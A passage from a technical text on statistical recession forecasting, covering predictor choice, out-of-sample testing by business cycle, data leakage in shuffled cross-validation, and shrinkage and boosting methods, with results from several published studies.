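Crump and Gospodinov's extra predictor is an exception because it raised the forecast. Their larger model gave 83 per cent in late 2023 and 75 per cent in April 2025, and both were further from the outcome than the April 2025 forecast from the spread alone. The 68 per cent band around the 75 per cent forecast ran from 67 to 82 per cent, which was narrower than the simple model's band even though the larger model did worse.

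### A list at the end of 2026

The gauges again show little sign of recession. The New York Fed model gave a 25 per cent chance of recession in November 2026, based on a spread of 0.22 points in November 2025. By July 2026 its year-ahead figure had fallen to 15 per cent. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) reported on 24 November that the ten-year yield was 0.29 points above the two-year. The Sahm rule, which signals a recession when unemployment has risen by half a point from its recent low, stood at zero.

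The ten-year minus two-year spread is narrowing, though. On 1 December 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026) put it at 0.19 percentage points, down from above 0.70 earlier. If Engstrom and Sharpe are right, this spread adds little to the near-term forward spread. Forecasts based on judgement are more pessimistic than those from the models. Pringle reports that Oxford Economics, a consultancy, expects a "deep and painful" recession.

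A reasonable list for a forecast twelve months ahead starts with the term spread, which turned negative before all three recessions since 1998. The excess bond premium is the best candidate for a second predictor because it measures something different and has a clear mechanism, although its record since 2012 is too limited to be sure that it helps. If the short-term rate is included, it should be measured relative to its own recent average. A forecaster should use either the term spread or the near-term forward spread, not both. Lagged spreads and stock prices belong on a list for horizons of three quarters or less. A leading index that already contains a yield spread is hard to justify alongside the spread itself.

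The forecaster should also record the date, the definitions and expected signs of the predictors, and every predictor considered and rejected. The short list still comes from economists who studied the same nine recessions, so its fit to those recessions will overstate how well it predicts. The next recession will be the first that could not have influenced the choice of predictors.

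## Testing on business cycles the model has not seen

After making a short list of predictors, a forecaster tests whether each one improves forecasts of recessions that were not used to fit the model. The standard method is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. With recession data, the result depends heavily on how the forecaster divides the months. When Puglia and Tucker switched from random groups of months to whole business cycles, probit moved from last to first among six algorithms.

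### How shuffled months leak

Ordinary 5-fold cross-validation assigns the months to five groups at random. It fits the model on four groups and forecasts the fifth, repeating this until it has forecast each group once. This would be a fair test if the months were independent.

Suppose the target is whether a recession occurs at any time in the next twelve months. By Puglia and Tucker's dates, the recession of 2007–2009 makes the answer "yes" for 30 forecast months in a row, from December 2006 to May 2009. Random assignment puts about 24 of these months in the training data and six in the test data, so a model may well be tested on May 2008 after being fitted to April and June 2008.

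When the test months come from the same business cycles as the training months, a rule with no economics in it can do very well. Between January 1972 and mid-2018, the answer switched between "yes" and "no" only ten times, so copying the previous month's answer is right about 98 per cent of the time. A model cannot do this directly, because its inputs include no dates. But interest rates and survey results change little from one month to the next, and several of them together nearly identify the date. A flexible algorithm can therefore learn to label a month a recession if its values are close to those of 2008. It will then get the held-out months of 2008 right, although the next recession may look quite different.

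Such leakage should grow with the number of predictors and the flexibility of the algorithm. For example, Puglia and Tucker fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random resamples of the data. With the term spread alone, it classified 81.2 per cent of months correctly in the shuffled test and 77.3 per cent when tested on later business cycles. Adding the federal funds rate raised the shuffled score to 87.6 per cent but lowered the score on later cycles to 48.3 per cent. The level of the funds rate roughly identifies the decade, which helps only if the training data include other months from the same decade.

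The problem also affects exchange rate forecasts. Olszewski's *Yield curve forecasting using the Nelson-Siegel model* cites Rubaszek and Sznajderska (2026), who found that XGBoost, another algorithm built from decision trees, forecast significantly better than a random walk only when the test design let information leak.

### A sound test, step by step

A better test imitates a forecaster who does not know the future. The following steps test a twelve-month forecast on the business cycle that ended with the recession of 2007–2009.

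1. Split by whole business cycles. A cycle runs from the start of an expansion to the end of the recession that follows, in this case from December 2001 to June 2009. All of its months go into the test together.
2. Expand the window. The training data contain only months before December 2001. For the next test, the forecaster adds the cycle just tested and fits the model again.
3. Tune inside the training part. Many algorithms have settings to choose, such as the depth of a tree or the size of a penalty. A forecaster who tries ten settings on the test cycle and reports the best has in effect trained on that cycle.
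4. Leave a gap for the horizon. The outcome for a forecast made in November 2001 depends on the twelve months to November 2002, which lie inside the test cycle. Training must therefore stop at November 2000, the last month whose twelve-month window had closed. For a forecast of one particular month h months ahead, the gap is h months.
5. Use data as first published, including the recession dates. A forecaster in December 2001 knew that a recession had begun, because the NBER had announced the peak the month before, but did not learn until 2003 that it was already over.

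The gap in step 4 removes eleven of the 20 "yes" months produced by the 2001 recession. The gap should still apply to those months, even though the NBER's announcement in November 2001 had already confirmed them. A "no" always takes the full twelve months to confirm, so keeping the early "yes" months while waiting for the "no" months would make recessions look more common than they are.

Step 5 matters most for measures of output. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2026) repeats an example from the economist James Hamilton. The GDP figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year, revised figures showed that GDP had fallen in three successive quarters of 2001. A model tested on the revised figures would get credit for a warning that no forecaster could have had at the time.

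Market prices such as Treasury yields do not have this problem, but series estimated with a statistical model, such as the term premium or the excess bond premium, do, because re-estimating the model on longer data changes the values for past months. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive stores earlier versions of many US series, which makes step 5 laborious but possible. Where no earlier versions exist, the forecaster can at least lag each series by its publication delay.

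### Puglia and Tucker's comparison

Puglia and Tucker wanted to know whether machine-learning methods forecast recessions better than probit does. They used nine predictors. Five of them appeared in the previous section: the term spread, the excess bond premium, the federal funds rate, and three-month changes in share prices and in the Leading Economic Index. The other four were:

- the Chicago Fed's index of national financial conditions
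- the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index of business conditions
- the chance of recession according to a survey of professional forecasters
- the six-month change in the five-year term premium.

They built 106 predictor sets from these, starting with single predictors and adding more to the ones that did well. Two of the sets, with 12 and 20 predictors, also contain series that Puglia and Tucker added mainly as noise or duplication, to see which methods still worked well. They fitted every set with six algorithms: probit, the random forest, a small neural network, a support-vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes), and XGBoost and LightGBM, which add decision trees one at a time and fit each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

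The data run from January 1972 to June 2019 and provide 558 monthly forecasts. They cover seven business cycles, the last of which had not yet ended in a recession. The first test trained the model on the three cycles up to November 1982 and used it to forecast the cycle that ended in 1991. Each of the three later tests added one more cycle to the training data.

Puglia and Tucker scored the forecasts by accuracy, the share of months classified correctly when a probability above 50 per cent counts as "yes". They would have preferred a measure based on precision and recall, but neither such a measure nor the ROC AUC works in a cycle without a recession. The table shows average accuracy over all 106 predictor sets.

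| Algorithm | Shuffled 5-fold | By cycle | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.063 |
| Random forest | 0.926 | 0.854 | 0.072 |
| XGBoost | 0.925 | 0.863 | 0.062 |
| Support-vector machine | 0.921 | 0.854 | 0.067 |
| Neural network | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.053 |
| Probit | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.033 |

Every method's score falls when the test uses whole cycles, and probit's falls least. A probit has one coefficient per predictor and can only draw a straight boundary through the data, so it cannot bend that boundary to fit the months of 2008. Puglia and Tucker attribute the other methods' weaker results to small, sparse data, since those methods were designed for datasets many times larger.

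Puglia and Tucker's test is stricter than the shuffled one, but it does not follow all five steps. It leaves no gap before the test cycle, so the twelve-month windows of the last training months reach into it. This probably did little harm. Each training part ends in the last month of a recession, so the answer for the eleven months before it was already "yes", and only the answer for that final month depended on the test cycle. Puglia and Tucker also do not describe any attempt to rebuild the data as first published. They point out that the Leading Economic Index and the survey arrive with a lag, while the ADS index is available in real time, but the ADS index draws on payrolls and GDP, which the statistical agencies revise.

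Tuning probably made more difference. Puglia and Tucker chose the settings of the machine-learning methods by shuffled cross-validation within the training cycles. They did not use the test cycle for tuning, so the results are still valid out-of-sample scores. But shuffled cross-validation favours settings that let an algorithm memorise episodes, which makes it worse at predicting new ones. Probit has no settings to tune, so it avoided this problem. Tree methods tuned by holding out whole cycles might have come closer to probit's performance or beaten it.

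### Where probit's lead comes from

Puglia and Tucker write that probit's advantage "occurs broadly over all outer loop iterations", meaning in all four test cycles. Their averages by cycle only partly support this. The column for a forecaster who always answers "no" is not from their paper and was calculated from the NBER dates.

| Test cycle | Always "no" | Probit | LightGBM | XGBoost | Probit minus XGBoost |
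|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1991 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.812 | −0.014 |
| 1991–2001 | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.839 | +0.058 |
| 2001–2009 | 0.670 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.839 | +0.002 |
| From 2009 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.964 | +0.013 |
| Average | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.863 | +0.015 |

Probit's margins over XGBoost in the four cycles add up to 0.059, of which 0.058 comes from the 1991–2001 cycle. That cycle has 128 months, so nearly all of probit's net lead comes from classifying about seven more months correctly. Against LightGBM, the same cycle contributes 0.045 of a total of 0.052. Probit does lead the neural network, the random forest and the support-vector machine in all four cycles, though often by less than 0.01.

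Always forecasting "no recession" gives perfect accuracy in the last cycle, which had no recession, so the small differences there reflect only false alarms. This constant forecast also matches the average probit in the 1982–1991 cycle. The models clearly beat it only in the 2001–2009 cycle, where probit and XGBoost were level. Over the four cycles its accuracy averages 0.829, compared with 0.800 for a probit on the term spread alone. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. It does not improve when the forecast probability rises from 5 to 45 per cent before a recession, and it counts a missed recession month as no worse than a false alarm. The log score would have worked in all four cycles and distinguished these cases.

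The next cycle has since provided another test of the flexible methods. In Puglia and Tucker's data, every month with a spread below −0.5 percentage points had a recession within the following year. The machine-learning curves for the spread alone therefore rise steeply and reach a probability of about 85 per cent at that level, while the probit curve reaches it only at a spread of about −1.5. In May 2023 the spread was about −1.7, so both kinds of model would have given a false alarm. The flexible models would have given it earlier and for longer, because they had closely fitted a pattern from a few past inversions.

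### What more predictors added

Average accuracy by cycle rises with the number of predictors, from 0.759 with one to 0.896 with five and 0.906 with seven, then falls to 0.884 with eight and 0.762 with twenty. These averages probably overstate the benefit of adding predictors, because Puglia and Tucker built the larger sets from predictors that had already done well in the smaller ones. A fairer comparison uses a single family of sets in which each set contains the one before.

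| Predictors | Probit, by cycle | LightGBM, by cycle | LightGBM, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.810 |
| + leading index | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.905 |
| + change in term premium | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.934 |
| + financial conditions | 0.920 | 0.876 | 0.943 |
| + excess bond premium | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.953 |
| + share prices | 0.875 | 0.908 | 0.955 |
| + survey of forecasters | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.962 |
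| + federal funds rate | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.968 |

In the shuffled test, LightGBM improves with every added predictor. In the test by cycle, neither method gains much after the second. Puglia and Tucker conclude that predictors beyond the spread and the leading index add little. Their significance tests mostly support this, though those tests treat the months as independent. Adding many more predictors is risky. With the 20-predictor set, the random forest scored 0.968 in the shuffled test but 0.710 by cycle, which is well below the score of the constant "no".

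The scores are also noisy. The best of the 636 combinations tested by cycle, a probit with six predictors including the ADS index, scored 0.954. Adding share prices lowered the score to 0.899, and replacing the ADS index with the leading index lowered it to 0.917. Such large differences between similar sets of predictors suggest that 0.954 was partly luck, as one would expect of the highest score among hundreds.

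The large gain from the leading index calls for some caution. Its designers chose the components knowing about past recessions, so some of its success in old cycles comes from hindsight. But the two-predictor probit still scores 0.889 when the ADS index replaces the leading index, so most of the gain remains.

The other reason for the index's advantage over the spread is the way the target is defined. A "yes" means that at least one of the next twelve months is a recession month, so it also covers months when a recession is already under way. By the NBER dates, about half of the "yes" months since 1972 are of this kind. An index of current activity is good at identifying them because production and employment are already falling. A forecaster who wants early warning should score the months before the peak separately, or forecast a single month a year ahead.

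### Which data should choose the settings

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, found that tuning on past forecasts works badly, although the advice to respect the calendar seems to favor it. This method holds back the most recent part of the training data, forecasts it month by month, and keeps the settings that did best. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the settings by forecasting five monthly series, including industrial production, unemployment and inflation, at five horizons over almost forty years. K-fold cross-validation did best on average, followed by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which works like Akaike's but has a penalty that grows with the sample. They attribute the poor results of tuning on past forecasts mainly to recessions.

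*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020), a later version of the paper, reports that K-fold tuning matched BIC overall in out-of-sample R², while tuning on past forecasts was about 0.8 points worse. K-fold did better than past-forecast tuning in both expansions and recessions, but its lead was larger in recessions. With many predictors, the lead was about 0.5 points in expansions and 2.6 in recessions. With few predictors, it was about 0.8 and 1.3. The recession estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.6 to 1.0.

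A likely reason is that the recent past often contains few recession months. A forecaster in 2006 who tuned on the previous ten years would have had eight, all in 2001. K-fold tuning also uses the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s.

This does not contradict the case for testing by cycle, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used K-fold only to choose settings and scored every model on later data. They also forecast targets such as industrial production, which has a new value every month. A recession indicator can stay the same for years, so shuffled tuning on it is much more likely to give misleading results.

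For recession models, a sensible compromise is to leave out one whole cycle at a time within the training part. With five training cycles, the forecaster fits the model on four, scores it on the fifth, repeats this until each cycle has been left out once, and keeps the settings with the best average log score. This uses every training recession to choose the settings without splitting any recession between fitting and scoring. Some of these fits use later cycles to forecast earlier ones, but the final score still comes from a cycle after all the training cycles.

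The forecaster should not tune on the full dataset and then run the expanding window with those settings, because the test cycles would help choose them. According to Puglia and Tucker, Holopainen and Sarlin did something similar in a study of early-warning models and found that machine learning beat conventional methods. Some of that advantage may come from this leakage.

### The cost of holding data back

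Any test on unseen data fits its models on less data than the final forecast will use. Puglia and Tucker's first test had 131 months of training data, against 558 in the full sample, so each extra coefficient added roughly four times as much estimation error as it would with all the data. Testing by cycle is therefore biased towards small models, most strongly in the earliest cycles.

Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, compared three ways of choosing predictors: applying Akaike's criterion to all the data, choosing by out-of-sample performance, and using one part of the data to choose the predictors and another to estimate their coefficients. They concentrated on weak predictors, whose effects are about as large as the error in estimating them. For many strengths of predictor, the two methods that hold data back forecast poorly when used in the conventional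 way, but did well when combined with bagging, which repeats the whole selection on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts.

Their result is a good reason not to drop a predictor just because it lost narrowly in a backtest. It is a weaker reason to use Akaike's criterion here, because the criterion's penalty is far too small when neighbouring months are this dependent. A forecaster can use the test on unseen cycles to reject models that fail badly and to estimate how accurate the final forecast will be. The forecaster should then refit the chosen model on every month with a known outcome.

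### Choosing a method by its backtests

Michaillat goes further by using backtesting to choose the rule that selects the model. The aim is to detect as early as possible that a recession has begun, not to forecast one a year ahead. The difference mattered in 2008. According to Hamilton, the recession probability from Wright's yield-curve model peaked at 50 per cent in April 2007 and was 0.1 per cent in August 2008, eight months into the recession.

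Detection allows Michaillat to use the unemployment and job vacancy rates, which go back to 1929 and cover 15 recessions. The vacancy rate is revised a month after its first release and changes very little after that, so the real-time figures are close to the final ones.

Michaillat smooths and combines the two series in 95,832 ways. For each resulting indicator, Michaillat looks for a pair of thresholds that would have caught every recession in the training data without a false alarm. The recession probability is zero below the lower threshold, rises linearly between the two, and is 100 per cent above the upper one. Over 1929–2025, 1,028 indicators pass, none of them based on unemployment alone.

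All 1,028 indicators have a perfect record, so they cannot be ranked by fit. Michaillat compares 34 rules for choosing among them. Some pick the indicators that give the earliest first warning, others those that reach certainty soonest, and others those with the widest gap between the thresholds. Michaillat applies each rule to data up to a cutoff, then tests its selection on the next episode. The score adds up how far the probability falls short of 100 per cent in each recession month, so lower is better. For 2023–2024, when the labour market slowed but no recession came, the score is the total probability itself. At each date, Michaillat uses the rule with the best average score over the episodes completed so far.

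| Episodes tested | Rule in use | Score | Rank among 34 rules | Best score of any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1984 | widest gap | 7.94 | 26 | 2.00 |
| 1985–1994 | soonest certain, average of five | 1.54 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1995–2004 | soonest certain | 1.35 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 2005–2014 | soonest certain | 4.25 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 2015–2021 | soonest certain | 1.13 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2022–2025 | soonest certain | 6.96 | 25 | 1.06 |

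The first choice rested on a single earlier recession, that of 1973–1975, and ranked 26th on the next one. The following four choices did well, but the last ranked 25th because its indicator reached a recession probability of 100 per cent in July 2024. The method detected all six recessions since 1978. Its first warnings came on average 1.2 months after a recession began and 5.2 months before the NBER announced it.

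Rules that chose the earliest first warnings on the training data ranked in the middle before 2022, but fell to the bottom seven places after the slowdown, which did not become a recession. The earlier tests could not have produced this change because they scored only recession months and ignored false alarms in expansions. A detector stuck permanently at 100 per cent would average 3.43, better than the winning rule's 3.71. Michaillat's method excludes such a detector because every candidate must have a clean record in the training data, but the score alone would not rule it out. Accuracy, the measure that Puglia and Tucker used, instead favours a model that always predicts no recession. A forecaster can detect both problems by scoring constant forecasts before comparing any models.

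Michaillat's simulation also used more knowledge than a forecaster at the time would have had. Researchers compiled the long historical series for vacancies and for early unemployment only in the past two decades, and Michaillat acknowledges having seen the whole history before designing the method. The idea of combining unemployment with vacancies came from earlier work on the same recessions.

Retraining on data that include the slowdown replaced the indicator that had given the false alarm. The new indicator gave a recession probability of zero in August 2026. Before the slowdown it had made no errors, with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.53 percentage points. It peaked at 0.47 during the slowdown, so Michaillat's method raised the lower threshold to 0.47, leaving the two only 0.06 points apart.

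## Using a large set of predictors with less estimation error

Puglia and Tucker's probit improved little after its second predictor, but each added predictor meant estimating another free coefficient. A forecaster can use a hundred series without estimating a hundred free coefficients. Some ways to do this are to shrink the coefficients toward zero, combine the series into a few averages, build the model in small steps and stop early, or reduce each series to a yes/no warning. These methods all add some bias but reduce estimation error, and they have worked best for forecasts a few months ahead.

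### Shrinking a coefficient

Suppose a predictor's true coefficient is 0.5 and the standard error of its estimate is also 0.5. The forecaster can use the full estimate, use half of it, or drop the predictor.

| Choice | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half the estimate | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Zero | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The mean squared error of a coefficient estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Halving the estimate for this predictor halves both the mean squared error and the expected loss in log-likelihood. At a design effect of 13, estimating the coefficient freely loses an expected 6.5 nats over 700 months. Dropping the predictor would lose the same amount, while using half the estimate would lose 3.25.

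Multiplying the estimate by c gives a mean squared error of c²s² + (1 − c)²θ², where θ is the true coefficient and s is the standard error. The best c is θ²/(θ² + s²), which is one half here. Halving the estimate lowers the mean squared error only if the true coefficient is less than about 1.7 standard errors from zero. With a true coefficient of 1.5 and the same standard error, halving would raise the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.625.

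Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients by minimising −ℓ + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²), where ℓ is the log-likelihood. Choi and colleagues used an L1 penalty but could have used this squared penalty instead. If the log-likelihood has curvature I in a coefficient over the whole sample, ridge multiplies the estimate by I/(I + 2λ). If months are independent, a standard error of 0.5 means a curvature of 4, so λ = 2 halves the estimate. The penalty also keeps coefficients finite when the predictors separate recessions from expansions.

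Bayesian shrinkage is the same calculation with a different justification. Before seeing the data, the forecaster assumes that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, then uses the data to move the estimate away from zero. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the unshrunk estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the result is again half the unshrunk estimate.

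Dependence between months also affects how much to shrink. With a design effect of 13 and a true standard error of 0.5, ordinary software reports 0.5/√13 = 0.14. The formula for c then gives 0.93 instead of 0.5, so the forecaster hardly shrinks at all. A ridge penalty should be 13 times as large as it would be if the months were independent.

### Counting effective coefficients

A forecaster can rewrite 100 economic series as 100 uncorrelated weighted sums, called principal components, ordered by how much of the variation in the data they account for. Because economic series move together, the first few components usually account for most of it. Suppose that the log-likelihood has a curvature of 1,100 for each of the first four components and 30 for each of the other 96. A ridge penalty with 2λ = 300 then shrinks the estimated coefficients on the first four to 79 per cent of their unpenalized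 values and the rest to 9 per cent. The sum of these fractions over all 100 components, about 12, is the effective number of coefficients, which replaces K in Akaike's penalty.

| Method | Kept on each of 4 large components | Kept on each of 96 small ones | Effective coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Ridge | 79% | 9% | 12 |
| Regression on four components | 100% | 0 | 4 |

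Regression on principal components uses only the first few components as predictors. The weights that define the components come from the predictor series alone, so a forecaster can estimate 100 weights without fitting them to nine recessions.

Components also average out noise. Suppose that each of 50 series is a common signal with variance 1 plus its own independent noise with variance 4. The average of all 50 has a correlation of 0.96 with the signal, compared with 0.45 for a single series. But the pattern that explains most of the variation in 100 series may have little to do with future recessions. For example, a forecaster could discard a small component that contains most of the term spread's variation.

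Boosting builds a model in small steps:

1. Start with the base rate as the forecast for every month.
2. Fit each candidate predictor, on its own, to the errors of the current forecast.
3. Take the candidate that reduces the errors most and add a fraction of its fit, say a tenth, to the model.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of steps.

Stopping early is a form of shrinkage. If the same predictor were chosen in every round and each round closed a tenth of the remaining gap, its coefficient would reach 65 per cent of its full value after ten rounds and 96 per cent after 30. A predictor that is never chosen keeps a coefficient of zero.

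A small example in *Boosting Recessions* (Ng, 2013) shows why stopping the algorithm matters. It classifies the twelve months of 2001 using values from three months earlier of a help-wanted index, a survey of manufacturers and a yield spread. The first rule, a cut-off on the help-wanted index, gets February and October wrong. The algorithm raises the weight of those two months from one twelfth to one quarter each and looks for the next rule. After five rules it classifies all twelve months correctly, but this gives no evidence of how well it would classify any other recession.

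### 106 series under one prior

Fornaro (2015), in *Forecasting U.S. Recessions with a Large Set of Predictors*, tested Bayesian shrinkage on sets of five to 106 monthly series. With three lags of each series, the largest model has 318 slopes, more than the 250 months in the first training sample, which ends in November 1979. Fornaro then forecast every month to February 2009, a period with five recessions, adding a month to the training data each time.

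Fornaro chose the shrinkage for each larger set of predictors so that the model would fit as well in sample as a five-series model estimated without shrinkage. The prior standard deviation of a coefficient falls from about 0.16 with ten series to 0.03 with 106. This method stops the fit from rising as series are added, but it ties the shrinkage to the five-series model, which has 15 slopes and is probably overfitted itself.

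The table gives Brier scores, which are half the scores Fornaro reports. The fit is a pseudo R² over the full sample. The constant forecast, which is not in the paper, uses the base rate. By the NBER dates, this is 14.8 per cent in both the first training sample and the test period.

| Predictors | In-sample fit, no shrinkage | 1 month ahead, no shrinkage | 1 month ahead, shrunk | 12 months ahead, no shrinkage | 12 months ahead, shrunk |
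|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 series | 0.74 | 0.065 | – | 0.125 | – |
| 10 series | 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.155 | 0.130 |
| 20 series | 0.82 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.165 | 0.135 |
| 30 series | 0.89 | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.175 | 0.120 |
| 106 series | 0.95 | 0.085 | 0.055 | 0.165 | 0.115 |
| Four components of the 106 | 0.77 | 0.050 | – | 0.130 | – |
| Constant | 0 | 0.126 | – | 0.126 | – |

Without shrinkage, the 106-series model fits past data almost perfectly but forecasts much worse than a constant twelve months ahead. Shrinkage cuts the model's error by about a third at both the one-month and twelve-month horizons. One month ahead, the model with shrinkage has less than half the error of the constant, and a model with four principal components does slightly better.

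Twelve months ahead, the shrunken 106-series model beats the constant by only 0.011. The five-series model, which Fornaro did not shrink, scores 0.125 in one table and 0.135 in another, so a difference of this size deserves little weight. The large model's twelve-month probabilities rise before recessions but never get very high. Fornaro used revised data and left a real-time test for later work.

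### Boosting and Bayesian averaging

Ng applied boosting to 132 monthly series and the recession indicator, with up to twelve lags of each, for a total of 1,596 candidate predictors. Each round picked one series at one lag and split it at a cut-off. For forecasts twelve months ahead on data from 1961 to 2011, the algorithm gave some weight to 80 of 532 candidates with up to four lags and to 107 of 1,596 with up to twelve.

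Most of the predictors contributed little to the fit. Boosting gives each predictor a score for how much it improved the fit, and the scores add up to 100. Fewer than ten predictors scored above 2 at any horizon, and most of those were interest-rate spreads. The important predictors differed between forecasts three, six and twelve months ahead.

The forecasts were much less impressive than the selection. Ng re-estimated the model on 407 rolling windows of 180 months, and none of the versions predicted the 1990 recession. The twelve-month model put the chance of recession at 0.2 per cent for November 1999 and 74 per cent for January 2000, more than a year before the 2001 recession began. For the recession that began after the December 2007 peak, it put the chance at 65 per cent for February 2007, then gave lower figures, then 54 per cent for December 2007. Ng calls such signals "sporadic and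 easy to miss".

Ng concludes that the useful predictors change from one recession to the next. Models fitted before and after the mid-1980s did select different series, and neither fitted the other period well. But short windows would produce some of this instability even if the useful predictors had stayed the same. The window from December 1982 to November 1997 contains only one recession, which lasted eight months, and when many spreads move together, a few months of data can determine which one is selected.

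Berge (2013), in *Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, compared boosting with two ways of averaging. The data are 18 well-known monthly indicators from 1973 to 2013. One method gives equal weight to 18 forecasts, each from a logit on a single indicator. Bayesian model averaging instead considers models with every possible subset of the indicators, 262,144 in all, and gives more weight to those that fit better after a penalty for size. Berge also ran two versions of boosting, one with straight-line effects and one with smooth curves. These are the ROC AUCs for forecasts from May 1985 on, a period with three recessions:

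| Method | Current month | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Bayesian averaging | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.812 |
| Boosting, straight lines | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Boosting, curves | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.943 | 0.863 |

Equal weights do worst at every horizon. Averaging reduces noise when the series share a signal, but most of the 18 forecasts contain little information at any given horizon and dilute the few informative ones. In October 2008, ten months into a severe recession, the equally weighted forecast put the probability of recession in the current month at 48 per cent, its peak.

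The term spread is much harder to beat. In Berge's tests, neither Bayesian averaging nor straight-line boosting did better than the best single predictor twelve months ahead. On the full sample, straight-line boosting kept five of the 18 indicators at that horizon. Four of them had coefficients less than half as large as in a logit with all 18, but the coefficient on the spread was 80 per cent larger because its effect was no longer split with correlated series. Even so, a logit on the spread alone had a slightly better Bayesian information criterion than the boosted model (289.4 against 291.3), and the logit with all 18 was far worse at 369.5.

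Boosting with curves did improve on the best single predictor. Its advantage twelve months ahead was clear in absolute errors and borderline in squared errors (p = 0.10). But it gave no strong warning a year before the 2007–2009 recession. The highest twelve-month forecast from any of the four methods around that time was Bayesian averaging's 45 per cent for February 2008.

### State employment and data as first published

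Owyang, Piger and Wall (2013), in *Forecasting National Recessions Using State Level Data*, started with a small probit model that used the term spread, the federal funds rate, share prices, payroll employment and industrial production. They added a large set of similar series, employment growth in each state, because some states enter recession before the country as a whole. They used Bayesian averaging to set the weight on each state. Their forecasts cover January 1979 to August 2013, which contains five recessions.

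| Months ahead | Brier score, national series | Brier score, national and state series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.090 |

The state series improved forecasts for the current month and the next one, but were useless or harmful beyond that. Nearly all the gain came in recession months, when the average squared error of forecasts one month ahead fell from 0.235 to 0.115. Using data available at the end of February 2008, the model with state series put the chance of recession in March above 50 per cent. The national model took five months longer to do so. However, the state model's forecast for June 2008 fell back to 10 per cent.

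Owyang and colleagues also put every state in the model without any averaging and report that this did worse, but their scores don't clearly show it. One month ahead, the unaveraged model had a squared error of 0.10 in recession months, slightly better than the averaged model's 0.115. However, they report this comparison only for recession months, when an overfitted model that gives high probabilities too often can look good. In a check on data as first published, covering July 2007 to June 2011, the state series improved the forecasts for recession months, worsened those for expansion months, and left the overall score unchanged.

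*Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (Chung, 2023) uses 25 predictors and only data as they stood at the time, in 194 monthly snapshots. The forecasts start in November 2006. Each training sample has between 2.6 and 3.9 recession months per predictor, far below the rule of ten events. Chung compares an ordinary logit with logits that use a ridge penalty, an L1 penalty or a mixture of the two, at horizons from the current month to a year.

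The penalised logits predicted the 2007–2009 recession better than the ordinary logit at every horizon, and ridge did best. All of them missed the 2020 recession, so the evidence of success comes from a single recession. Chung also gave recession months extra weight in the penalised models, so their raw outputs overstate the chance of recession.

The tests also used the recession dates a forecaster would have had at the time. Chung assumes that the previous state continues until the NBER announces a turning point, so for more than a year after June 2009 the models learned from expansion months labelled as recession. A companion study, *Inside the black box* (Chung, 2023), found that neural networks with a memory for past months outperformed the ridge logit on the same data, especially at longer horizons, but that comparison rests on the same two recessions.

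### Yes/no warnings from 122 series

Billakanti and Shin used 122 of the 126 monthly US series in FRED-MD, a standard database. They coded each series as 1 when it was unusually weak relative to its own history and 0 otherwise. Forecasters have long used single warnings of this kind, such as an inverted yield curve. The closest earlier study, by Keilis-Borok and colleagues in 2000, used a method from earthquake prediction to combine six of them.

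The study uses one percentile as the cut-off for every series and sets it only from data for 1960–1989:

1. Turn series such as unemployment upside down, so that a low value always means weakness.
2. For each series, find the percentile at which each recession month falls among all the months of 1960–1989.
3. Take the median of those percentiles, which shows how weak the series typically is in a recession.
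4. Take the median of the 122 results as the common cut-off.

For example, if three series had typical recession percentiles of 10, 25 and 40, the cut-off would be 25, and each series would give a warning in about a quarter of the months.

The 122 warnings, with their values three, six and twelve months earlier, make 488 columns. Billakanti and Shin fit them with a ridge logit, and the penalty still accounts for most of the reduction in the effective number of coefficients. The yes/no step limits the influence of extreme months. A collapse in employment like that of April 2020 is coded as 1, the same as an ordinary weak month, so it cannot pull a coefficient far or send a forecast to 100 per cent by itself. The drawback is that a barely inverted yield curve and a deeply inverted one are also coded the same.

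They chose the penalty by forecasting five successive blocks of about 60 months before 1990, and kept it until 2024. If the blocks follow the calendar from 1960, two of the five (1965–1969 and 1985–1989) contain no recession, and in those blocks the penalty that gives the lowest probabilities scores best. Validating on whole business cycles would have avoided this.

These are the scores for the test forecasts, from 1990 to 2024:

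| Model | PR AUC, 3 months | PR AUC, 6 months | PR AUC, 12 months | Brier, 3 months | Brier, 6 months | Brier, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
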